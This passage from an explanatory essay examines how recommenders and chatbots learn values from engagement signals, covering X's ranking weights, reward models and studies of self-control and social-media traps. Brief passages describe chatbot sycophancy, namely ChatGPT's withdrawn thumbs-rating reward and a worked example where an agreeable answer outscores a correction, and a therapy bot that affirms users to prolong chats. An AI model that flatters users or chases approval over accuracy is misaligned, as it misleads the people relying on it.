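# Engagement signals as a source of learned values in recommender systems and chatbots

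## Engagement signals and how systems learn from them

A recommender system is software that selects items, such as posts, videos or products, from a large collection and ranks them for a particular person. Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until July 2023) all use one for their feeds. A chatbot such as ChatGPT composes its answers instead of selecting them, but its developers also train it partly on what users do. An engagement signal is a record of user behaviour that a system learns from. Examples include clicks, watch time, replies, votes, return visits, and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give to a chatbot's answers.

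A system learns a working standard for what to show or write from these records. This standard serves as the system's values in a limited, practical sense, because it determines which of two posts comes first or which of two answers becomes more likely. Developers choose what goes into the standard, but usually nobody writes down the result, and it can be hard to work out afterwards even with access to the code.

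### Kinds of signal

Some signals record a deliberate act, such as liking a post, replying to it, sharing it or marking it "not interested". Rating a chatbot's answer or picking the better of two answers side by side is also deliberate, and ratings of this kind are called user feedback. Other signals are passive. Watch time accumulates while a video plays, and a feed can log how long a post stayed on the screen whether or not the user was paying attention. Clicks and return visits fall between the two. Users choose to click, but they do so before seeing the content behind the headline, so a click reflects what they expected more than what they thought of the content. Users may come back the next day because they found the previous visit worthwhile, or only out of habit.

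A deliberate signal is not always favourable. Likes and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings show whether a user approves, but a record that someone replied does not, because people reply both to thank authors and to insult them.

Platforms combine many signals. Twitter's April 2023 ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, from retweeting and replying to lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). Facebook's recommendations use thousands of signals, including likes, comments and viewing, according to Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026).

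### Revealed, stated and considered preferences

Suppose a woman stays up until one most nights watching clips of strangers arguing. Her revealed preference, which an observer infers from what she chooses or does, is for those clips. If someone asks her the next day what she wants in her feed, she gives her stated preference, which is cookery lessons and news of her friends. Her considered preference is what she would choose with adequate information, real options and self-control. Here, that means she would know how late the clips would keep her up, have a decent alternative within easy reach, and be able to stop when she meant to. She might then choose to watch ten minutes of arguments and go to sleep. That may differ from her stated preference, because people sometimes answer carelessly or say what sounds respectable.

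Engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to react to them, relies on revealed preferences. As Milli and colleagues explain, it treats a user's engagement with a piece of content as a sign that the user wants to see it. Stated preferences have to be collected by asking, and Milli and colleagues asked users about each tweet whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Facebook now lets users type what they want more or less of, and Meta reports that recommendations respond within the same session, though the typed requests only supplement the inferred interests. Logs don't contain considered preferences, so a developer who wants to train on them has to estimate them from something else, and researchers have built formal models of people with inconsistent preferences partly for that purpose.

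### How a feed ranker works

When a user opens the app, the system first collects candidate posts. On X, as X (2026) documents in its public code repository, some candidates come from accounts the user follows and the rest from a machine-learning search through other people's posts. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's AI-assisted walk through the same code, puts the pool at a few thousand posts, of which 35 end up in the feed. For every candidate, a model estimates the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. The ranker then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the products, and sorts the posts by the total:

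score = Σ w_k · P(reaction k)

Here k runs over the kinds of reaction, P(reaction k) is the predicted probability that this user will react to this post in that way, and w_k is the weight the platform gives to that reaction. Unwelcome reactions, such as reports, have negative weights.

A hypothetical ranker counts only two reactions, with a weight of 1 for a like and 10 for a reply. Its model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply.

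| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34 |

Post B ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. This outcome depends on the reply weight, which neither the user nor either post's author controls. At a weight of 3 the two posts tie, and below 3 post A ranks first.

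The probabilities come from training on past behaviour. The platform logs which user saw which post and what the user did next, and training adjusts the model until it assigns high probabilities to reactions that happened and low ones to reactions that did not. Engineers used to choose by hand which features of a post or an author the model used. According to X's documentation, quoted in heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*, the company has removed all hand-made features and most rules of thumb. X now relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, which works from each user's history of likes, replies and shares.

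A real ranker also adjusts the scores after the sum. In X's code of August 2026, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a multiplier of 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to about fifteenth or sixteenth place. Engineers at X set these numbers themselves, rather than deriving them from user behaviour, because they wanted more variety and a better chance for newcomers than the sum alone would provide.

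### The weights X has published

X is unusual in having published its weights. Its earlier release in 2026 showed the architecture without them, as heise online pointed out, so outsiders could tell that a block counted against a post but not by how much. On 13 August 2026 X added the working values. Antipov (2026) lists most of them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report in the Russian trade press, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the same figures where the two overlap. The figures for the newest release, from about the end of November 2026, are less certain because they come only from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who goes through each version of the code with an AI model.

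| Predicted reaction | August 2026 | Newest release |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 | 20 |
| Reply to an original post by a mutual follow | 20 | 20 |
| Reply, otherwise | 5 | not given |
| Sending the post by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 | 4 |
| Repost | 1 | not given |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Click on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 | not given |
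| Bookmark | not given | 0 |
| Block | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 | −234 |

The weights in such a table multiply the probability that a given viewer will react, not a count of reactions that other people have already made. Many people misread them, dividing 234 by 0.5 and concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. X's engineers added a comment to the code the next day to correct this, as Antipov recounts. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so without a large weight they would hardly affect the score. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the possible like adds 0.025 to the August score and the possible report subtracts about 0.012.

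The weights therefore combine a correction for how rare a reaction is with a judgement about how much it matters. An outsider cannot separate the two without knowing how often each reaction occurs. The weights do determine how much a change in the chance of one reaction counts relative to a change in the chance of another. In August, a one-percentage-point increase in a post's chance of getting a reply counted as much as an increase of ten points in its chance of getting a like.

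These rates also change. When Twitter first published part of its algorithm in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered counted as much as 75, according to a reading relayed by NYU's CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics. By August 2026, an ordinary reply counted as much as five reposts. The model that supplies the probabilities has also changed, so the comparison is loose.

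### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube has changed the signals behind its recommendations over time, according to a 2021 company post by Cristos Goodrow, then a vice-president of engineering there. The recommendations at first relied heavily on clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails because a viewer who left at once counted the same as one who stayed. In 2012 YouTube moved to watch time, which addressed that problem but did not measure whether viewers thought their time was well spent. The company later began asking samples of viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Since most viewers never see a survey, it trained a model to predict the answers they would have given. The surveys added stated preferences to a system that had relied on preferences inferred from behavior.

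X has moved toward watch time. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, announced one model to predict more accurately how long users view a post and another to find posts they will read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* notes that X has not disclosed how much weight it will give these predictions relative to existing signals, and that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

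### How developers train a chatbot

Chatbots write answers rather than rank existing posts, so engagement signals affect them differently. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. Developers start with a base model, a network that has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. They train it further on example answers written by people or existing models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the developers' scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. A score that training pushes the model to increase is called a reward signal.

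A program can supply some reward signals directly, for instance by checking the result of a calculation. Others depend on human judgement, and people cannot read every answer that a model writes in training. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. The reward model learns to give each answer a number, r, such that the difference between the numbers predicts the choice. In the standard version,

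P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, people are equally likely to pick either one. If the scores differ by 1, people will pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Once trained, the reward model can score answers that no person has read. Its scores reflect what people chose, whatever their reasons, so if people tended to pick longer or more flattering answers, the model will tend to score such answers higher.

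OpenAI uses several reward signals together. They cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec (the company's written principles for how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The company acknowledges that the choice and weighting of these signals shape the models' behaviour. The arithmetic resembles that of the feed. In an invented example, one answer corrects a user's mistake and scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user liking, while another goes along with the mistake and scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 1 and liking a weight of 0.3, the correction wins by 1.02 to 0.87. If both have a weight of 1, the agreeable answer wins by 1.5 to 1.3. OpenAI added a reward signal from thumbs ratings in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days.

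User behaviour also matters after training. Before a launch, OpenAI gives the candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. A model that people like and use a lot is more likely to be released, even if user approval played no part in its training.

### Where the value choices enter

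Someone has to decide which behaviour counts. A bookmark on X is arguably a sign that a person found a post worth keeping, yet Mick found that X's public code gives bookmarks a weight of zero. The code also gives zero weight to its prediction of whether the viewer will finish a video. X has begun to label posts that fish for replies, and says its ranker does not count predicted replies to them. Mick believes this rule is live, though one switch for it is missing from the public code. Live or not, the rule involves a judgement that some replies are worth less than others, which could not have come from the record of replies alone.

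The weights are choices too, and X adjusts them often. In Mick's record, the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and −52.272 in mid-October. Each step was exactly 10%, which suggests that someone set the weights by hand rather than estimating them from data. The weight on replies was more consequential. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to get a reaction, because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. X had put a high value on replies, which anger produces, though nobody there had set out to favour anger. The company responded by raising the reply weight for friends' posts. Bier called this a "15x boost", but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* interprets the code as adding 15 to a base of 5, which is a fourfold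 increase. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) reports Bier's claim that ragebait fell sharply afterwards, though its writer remarks that their own feed suggested otherwise.

Platforms often choose how to weight engagement signals by experiment, but they still have to choose what the experiment measures. Milli and colleagues note that companies compare ranking algorithms in A/B tests, in which different users get different versions, to find those that keep people coming back. Platforms then keep the weights that produce more return visits, even if the ranking formula does not include return visits.

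The remaining choice is whose behaviour the system records, and companies sometimes make it by accident. In November 2026 Musk admitted that X had been counting video watch time on iPhones twice, and apologised for the poor clips that had spread through people's feeds. Playtech.ro's *Musk își cere scuze pentru videoclipurile proaste* gives the example of a four-second pause that X would have logged as eight. Any such system also has less accidental imbalances. People who use a service for hours a day leave more records than people who visit once a week, so the model learns more from the heavy users unless the developers correct for this. Readers who never like or reply to anything leave only passive signals. These imbalances affect other users more with a chatbot, because its developers usually train one model for everybody, whereas a feed computes a separate score for each user. If the developers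 use thumbs ratings as a reward, the minority who press the buttons help determine how the model answers everyone else.

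## Whether behaviour shows what people want on reflection

Developers who train on behaviour have good reasons to trust it. People who spend an evening on a feed give up other uses of that time, so returning night after night is some evidence that they value it, whereas a false survey answer takes no more effort than a true one. People do not always report their preferences honestly, as Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and the wording of a question can change the answer. Behavioural data also cover everyone who opens the app, though not equally, while few people fill in questionnaires. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, estimate that surveys yield orders of magnitude less data than logs do.

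If a man watches boxing every evening and a platform's engineers decide that he would be better off with documentaries, he can fairly question their authority to make that choice for him. Many users have no complaint about their habits. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a survey in which about 42% of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most thought that their phones made their lives better. The same brief cites estimates that a single social media platform gives Americans between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it.

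The case against is that people often choose under poor conditions. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, argue that users online often lack the information, options and self-control that a considered preference requires. Many users who dislike the angry tone of online argument still click on posts that outrage them. They may underestimate how much the habit will harm them over the years, have no better platform to use, or give in to an impulse. People also want to be where everyone else is, so they may use a platform more because their friends do than because they like it. Some values never show up in a choice at all, such as wanting public debate to serve democracy.

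These points weaken the argument that spending time on something shows a person values it, because that follows only if the person decided to spend the time. They also weaken the charge of paternalism where users themselves would like help stopping, but not where only the engineers disapprove. Logs do not distinguish these two cases.

### The impulsive self and the reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, the guest would have welcomed the refill. In their model, the platform is as well-meaning as the host and aims only to make users happy, so whatever goes wrong comes from misreading behaviour, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

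The user in the model has two selves and views items one after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next without thinking. If it does not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and takes into account what the impulsive self is likely to do once there. Four quantities describe the situation:

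- p, the moreishness of the content, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self.
- q, its span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time an item takes.

A session then has two phases. In the first, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, the reflective self gains v − W per item. Then it has had enough, but the user leaves only when the impulsive self lets go. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which brings nothing and costs W. Adding the phases gives

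average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Someone who continues with probability 0.5 after each item views 2 items on average, and someone who continues with probability 0.9 views 10. The second session looks five times as good in the logs, but its actual value depends on whether the person continued on impulse or on reflection. The table shows the calculation for items worth 6 each and an alternative use of time worth 1.

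| Span q | Moreishness p | Items wanted | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 8/9 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 10/11 | 2 | 12 | 0 |

The users in the second and third rows each view ten items. The third user gets no value after the second item, but the other eight still count as a success in the data. More detailed statistics on session length would not necessarily help. Swapping the third user's two probabilities, so that q is 8/9 and p is 0.5, leaves the frequency of every session length unchanged but raises the net value from 2 to 44.

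The last row shows the outcome for a platform that maximises session length and can change only the moreishness of its content. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content then gives the user a net value of exactly zero. If the content is slightly more moreish, the user's reflective self stops visiting the platform. As moreishness increases, engagement therefore rises steadily and then drops to zero. This is their explanation for why people use an app for hours a day and then delete it.

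Content usually varies in several respects at once. A funnier video, for example, may be both more moreish (harder to stop watching) and more worth watching. When moreishness and value rise together, engagement and net value can also rise together up to a point and then diverge, so engagement may be a good guide to net value over one range of content and a bad one over the next. If the most engaging content is strictly worse for the user than some other content on offer, it must either be more moreish or have a longer span and a lower value per item. The second case can occur even when the user isn't acting on impulse, such as when a viewer has to sit through a long series of instructional videos although one short video would have been enough.

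The model also makes the defence of revealed preference precise. If no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item, maximising engagement comes close to maximising what the user gains. But the platform observes only how long people stay, not p, q or v, so it can't directly check whether these conditions hold.

Long sessions combined with fewer people visiting at all suggest that the content is moreish, meaning hard to stop consuming, but not very valuable. Users leaving as soon as the app proposes a break suggests the same. If satisfaction ratings collected after each session first rise with session length and then fall, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Asking people how much of their time on the app they regret gives a measure of moreishness, but a platform should not simply minimise regret, since people who never open the app have nothing to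 regret.

Offering more choice does not always solve the problem either. If each thumbnail on a menu independently has a 20% chance of triggering the impulsive self, a menu of five has a 67% chance of doing so. A longer menu gives the reflective self better options but makes it less likely that this self does the choosing. In the cases Kleinberg and colleagues computed, the menu that maximised engagement tended to be longer than the one that was best for the user, although they also found an exception in which users became warier as the menu grew.

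All of this treats what people want on reflection as what they really want. The model also assumes that people, on reflection, know what a visit will be worth on average, and that using a platform today does not change how much they want to use it tomorrow. The experiments below are relevant to both of the model's assumptions.

### Whether users can train the system themselves

People who know that a feed learns from their behaviour can try to steer it, for example by skipping a video they would enjoy to avoid getting more like it. Shirali (2025) examines when this works in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. The paper divides decisions between the two selves slightly differently, with the reflective self choosing whether to accept a recommendation and the impulsive self choosing how long to stay. The algorithm is designed to maximise time spent, given the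 strategies users follow, and it updates its estimate of the user's type after every acceptance or refusal.

One of Shirali's examples is a woman who puts on music while she works. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. Suppose she listens to ten tracks at a time of the singer and four of calm music. The algorithm gets more listening from calm music only if she accepts the singer less than 40% of the time, because 40% of ten is four. So to get calm music, she has to keep turning down songs she likes.

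Whether this is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. If calm music is worth r_b to her and the singer r_a, and too few other listeners share her wish to change what the algorithm does by default, refusing pays only if she plans over more than

r_b / (r_b − r_a)

recommendations. With values of 10 and 5 she needs to look more than 2 recommendations ahead, and with values of 10 and 9, more than 10. The burden is heaviest where the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she wants, though a wrong recommendation also costs her least there. A listener who does not look that far ahead accepts the singer every time. The algorithm keeps recommending the singer, and her record is that of a satisfied customer.

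A small, deliberately inconvenient signal reduces the burden. If the woman can press a button to show that she does not want the singer, and pressing it lowers her payoff by 1, the horizon in the harder case falls from 10 recommendations to 7.4. The "not interested" button on X is such a signal because X's ranker gives it weight. Shirali extends the argument to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that keeps affirming its user may prolong conversations while delaying progress, and the user would have to steer it away from constant affirmation.

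The model is purely mathematical, and it assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, which is a strong assumption for someone half-listening at work. It also implies that once some users behave strategically, anyone reading the logs can't conclude that a person would have disliked an item she refused or wanted one she accepted.

### Self-control and phone use

The best measurement of how much use people would rather avoid comes from a 2020 field experiment in the United States, first reported in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded screen time. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, with two randomly assigned treatments.

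One treatment let participants set daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases participants could not override a limit once they had reached it. Nobody paid them to use the feature, yet 78% set limits that constrained their use and kept them through the final weeks. Their use of the six apps fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which they would have no reason to do if they wanted to use their phones as much as they did.

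For three weeks, the other treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. After the payments stopped, it stayed lower by 19 minutes a day for the next three weeks and by 12 minutes a day for the three weeks after that. This suggests that the apps are habit-forming, and that using them less for a while made people want them less. The Kleinberg model leaves out habit, which makes lapses of self-control more harmful because an extra half-hour today also increases tomorrow's use.

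Allcott and colleagues put the two results into an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how people respond to prices. The participants had also volunteered for a study of phone use, and the surveys walked them through choosing limits, which probably increased the effect. Reweighting the sample to resemble American adults raised the estimate. In a 2026 brief, they reported that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A ranker that treated everyone's time as equally good evidence of what they want would make small errors about the first group and large ones about the second.

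Participants in the control group predicted their use of the apps fairly accurately, underestimating it by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%. This fits fairly well with the idea that people, on reflection, know roughly what to expect when they open an app.

The effects on well-being were small. Paying people to cut back raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration, and the time limits had no statistically detectable effect on it. A separate deactivation experiment that Allcott and other co-authors published in 2025 found that five additional weeks off Facebook or Instagram improved a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs Americans about $20 billion a year. That is well below even the low estimate of what one platform is worth to them, so people can use a product more than they intend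 to and still be glad to have it.

This experiment informs only one condition of considered preferences, self-control. It finds a gap between how much people choose in advance to use the apps and how much they use them in the moment. It does not test which posts they would want to see in the hours they intended to spend there, which is what a ranking formula has to determine.

### Hurried and deliberate choices

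Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) come closer to that question in *Automating Automaticity*. They asked whether an algorithm learns different things from quick choices than from slow ones. Their test case was the tendency to favour people like oneself, which many people would disown if they noticed it.

In the first of two online experiments, 981 people picked four films from a list of 42. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation, and the researchers randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested different races and genders. Some participants had five minutes, were told this was not much, and saw a timer count down in milliseconds. Others had fifteen minutes, were told this was plenty, and saw a timer that counted in minutes. Participants with five minutes were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender's name suggested someone from their own group,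 on a base of about 18%. For participants with fifteen minutes, the difference was 1.4 points and only marginally significant.

The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the deliberate ones, and tested both on the same people. The algorithm trained on hurried choices ranked films recommended by the participant's own group 2.7 places above the others, compared with about one place for the algorithm trained on deliberate choices. In a second experiment with 753 white men, the gap between the algorithms was similar, at 3.3 places against 1.9. This result is harder to interpret because the choices themselves showed no significant favouritism in either condition, and if anything slightly less when participants were hurried. Agan and colleagues explain that an algorithm averages over many similar choices, so it can detect and amplify a bias too small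 to see in the raw data. That explains why the algorithms were biased at all, but it is weaker support for the claim that haste caused the bias.

The researchers also studied Facebook, asking 662 American users to share their screens over video calls and rate posts from the first 60 items in their News Feed on a scale from "can skip" to "definitely want to see". Facebook ranked posts higher when users wanted to see them more, so behaviour had given it some accurate information about what they wanted. But among posts that users rated equally, it ranked those by friends of the user's own race higher. Own-race posts in the least-wanted quarter ranked nearly as high as other friends' posts in the next quarter up. The researchers found no such bias in People You May Know, Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where users say they choose more carefully. Audits in India comparing Hindus and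 Muslims showed the same pattern.

The comparison between the two Facebook tools is suggestive at best, since they differ in more than how quickly users choose. Participants also rated suggested friends by how well they knew them rather than by how much they wanted to see them. The film experiment, which is cleaner evidence, shows that the same kind of people, choosing from the same films, can teach an algorithm different values depending on how hurried they are. Feeds mostly collect hurried choices. The experiment does not show whether slow choices are closer to what people really want, and Agan and colleagues concede that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain.

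### Platforms that their users would rather did not exist

The experiments so far concern individual lapses in self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied a problem that would remain even if everyone had perfect self-control. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The researchers would later draw a price at random and give the offer only to students whose answers implied they would take it, so exaggerating could cost students money.

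Students who used TikTok wanted an average of $55 to give it up alone, and those who used Instagram wanted $47. By the usual reading of revealed preference, the platforms make them better off. The averages fell to $39 and $37 when the researchers said they would also ask the other participating students at the university to quit for money, because a platform is worth less when fewer friends are on it. Finally, the researchers asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at once, including the respondent's own. TikTok users would pay an average of $24 to have this happen, and Instagram users $6. Among current users, 60% on TikTok and 46% on Instagram put a negative value on the platform's presence on campus.

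Both sets of answers can be sincere. A student may be right both to stay on TikTok as long as everyone else is there and to wish that everyone would leave. No app offers a joint exit, so her behaviour cannot reveal that she would prefer one. The researchers ran the same test on map apps, where missing out hardly matters, and people valued those apps under the last question too, so the students were probably not just expressing a dislike of technology companies.

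Non-users had an even stronger preference for a shutdown. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83% of those not on TikTok would pay something for a campus-wide deactivation. Non-users leave no engagement signals, so a system that learns only from its users cannot take their view into account.

In the same brief, only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, although 60% had been willing to pay to have it switched off on campus. For Instagram, 57% preferred a world without it and 46% had been willing to pay. The two questions differ, since one is about a whole world and the other about four weeks at one university. Still, differences this large mean that the share of "trapped" users depends heavily on how researchers ask, so asking people directly may not settle the matter.

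The sample may also overrepresent people who are tired of the platforms, since participants had to be willing to quit for a month. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Students thought there was about a 45% chance that the large Instagram deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely gave more negative valuations, which suggests that valuations would have been more negative if students had doubted it less.

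*How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026), an article from UNSW Business School, contrasts this explanation, that people stay because being off the network is worse, with addiction. Among users who said they wished the platform gone, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, and the main reason for 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. But the two explanations are compatible, since the same student may join because her friends are there and then scroll for an hour longer than she intended.

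Together, these findings also cast doubt on the large estimates of what platforms are worth. Researchers usually get these estimates by asking how much money people would accept to quit while everyone else stays. Part of that amount is compensation for being left out, which wouldn't happen if the platform didn't exist. For the same reason, experiments in which individuals take a break may understate how good people would feel if their friends took one too.

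A student who wishes TikTok did not exist may still prefer the video it shows her to the one ranked just below it, so the result doesn't imply that TikTok ranks videos badly for people already using it. The result casts more doubt on measures of whether and how long people use the app, such as return visits and total time, than on their choices between two posts.

### Why nobody observes a considered preference directly

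A choice shows a considered preference only if people have all three of information, options and self-control, and researchers can supply only one of these at a time. A time limit helps with self-control but doesn't tell people how the feed will have affected their sleep or politics in five years. Giving people more time to choose lets them think about the films on the list but doesn't add any. A campus-wide deactivation adds a missing option, but students have to put a price on it before experiencing it. Each method also produces just another choice or answer, and someone still has to argue that the conditions behind it were better.

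Franklin and colleagues cite a formal proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer cannot learn both a person's preferences and how rational the person is from behaviour alone, without making normative assumptions. Suppose a man says every morning that he will have salad and has chips every noon. He may want salad and lack willpower, or he may want chips and say "salad" because it sounds better. Both explanations fit his behaviour, however many of his lunches an observer records, so choosing between them requires an assumption about when people choose well. The proof is as much a problem for those who defend behaviour as evidence of what people want as it is for their critics, because taking choices at face value also assumes that people choose what is best for them.

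Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, conclude that algorithms should infer the state of mind behind a click instead of only predicting the click. That at least makes explicit the assumption about which state of mind reflects what a person wants, so others can dispute it. The usual assumption favours the calm, forward-looking self. But Franklin and colleagues note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the emotional and dynamic parts of their lives, and some research has found emotional decisions to be more consistent than unemotional ones. Which conditions are ideal for judging what people want depends partly on their preferences about their own preferences, which also vary in strength. The woman who stays up until one in the morning watching videos of strangers arguing may only faintly wish she preferred cookery lessons. Franklin and colleagues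 warn that such a weak wish should not automatically override a strong liking.

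## What engagement-based ranking adds to a feed

A feed can contain many angry posts for reasons unrelated to ranking. Someone who follows forty political campaigners will see plenty of anger in any order. Amplification means showing a kind of content more often than a stated baseline would, so whether a feed amplifies anger can depend on the baseline chosen. Suppose 30% of the posts in a woman's feed are angry, compared with 20% across the platform, 25% among the accounts she follows, and 40% among the posts she looks up herself. Her feed amplifies anger relative to the platform and the accounts she follows, but reduces it relative to her own searches.

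The usual baseline is a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Comparing against it holds constant whom a person follows. Milli and colleagues point out that many earlier studies did not do this, so their finding that emotional posts got more engagement could have arisen because people choose to follow emotional accounts. The baseline does not show which posts people would choose from the accounts they follow. A user may prefer the angrier posts but have no way to ask for them, in which case a ranker that favours them gives her what she wants.

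A chronological feed has its own bias, since it gives the most space to whoever posts most often. Past ranking also affects it, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors may learn to write what the algorithm rewards. If both habits make followed accounts angrier, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one understates ranking's cumulative effect.

### Twitter in February 2023

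Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users through a crowd-working site. Each user installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed while hiding the page. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the user followed. Users could take part once in each of four waves, for a total of 1,730 sessions.

The participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged what emotions the author expressed, what they felt themselves, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged how partisan the tweet was, whether its author was hostile to the opposing side (out-group animosity), and whether it made them feel better or worse about each side. The table gives the difference between the algorithmic feed and the chronological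 one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 | not given |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 | not given |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | not given |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Out-group animosity | not asked | +0.24 |
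| Reader's view of the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores in the chronological feed spread around their average. If those scores followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would move the average from the 50th percentile of the chronological feed to about the 68th, and a shift of 0.24 would move it to about the 59th. The change looks more modest in percentages. Of the political tweets the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. For out-group animosity, the figures were 46% and 38%.

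About 16% of the political tweets the algorithm picked came from the reader's opponents, up from 11% in the chronological feed, while the share from the reader's own side hardly changed. The algorithm therefore did not confine people to tweets from their own side. People felt worse about their opponents after reading, though a reaction to one tweet may not last.

Users said they wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. For political content, people's answers therefore conflicted with how they spent their time. Some participants may have said they didn't want angry tweets because that seemed the respectable answer, and the survey could not detect this.

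The results are fairly robust for a study of this kind. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, and all their significant findings survived a correction for testing 26 outcomes. The pattern was the same when GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, judged the tweets in place of the readers. However, the sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general. Ten tweets are also about a third of what people view in a session, according to an earlier audit that Milli and colleagues cite.

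### The same tweets, ranked by what users said they wanted

To test whether users would have chosen the angrier tweets themselves, Milli and colleagues built another feed from participants' answers. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. If the algorithm only showed people what they would choose tweet by tweet, this stated-preference feed should have looked much like Twitter's.

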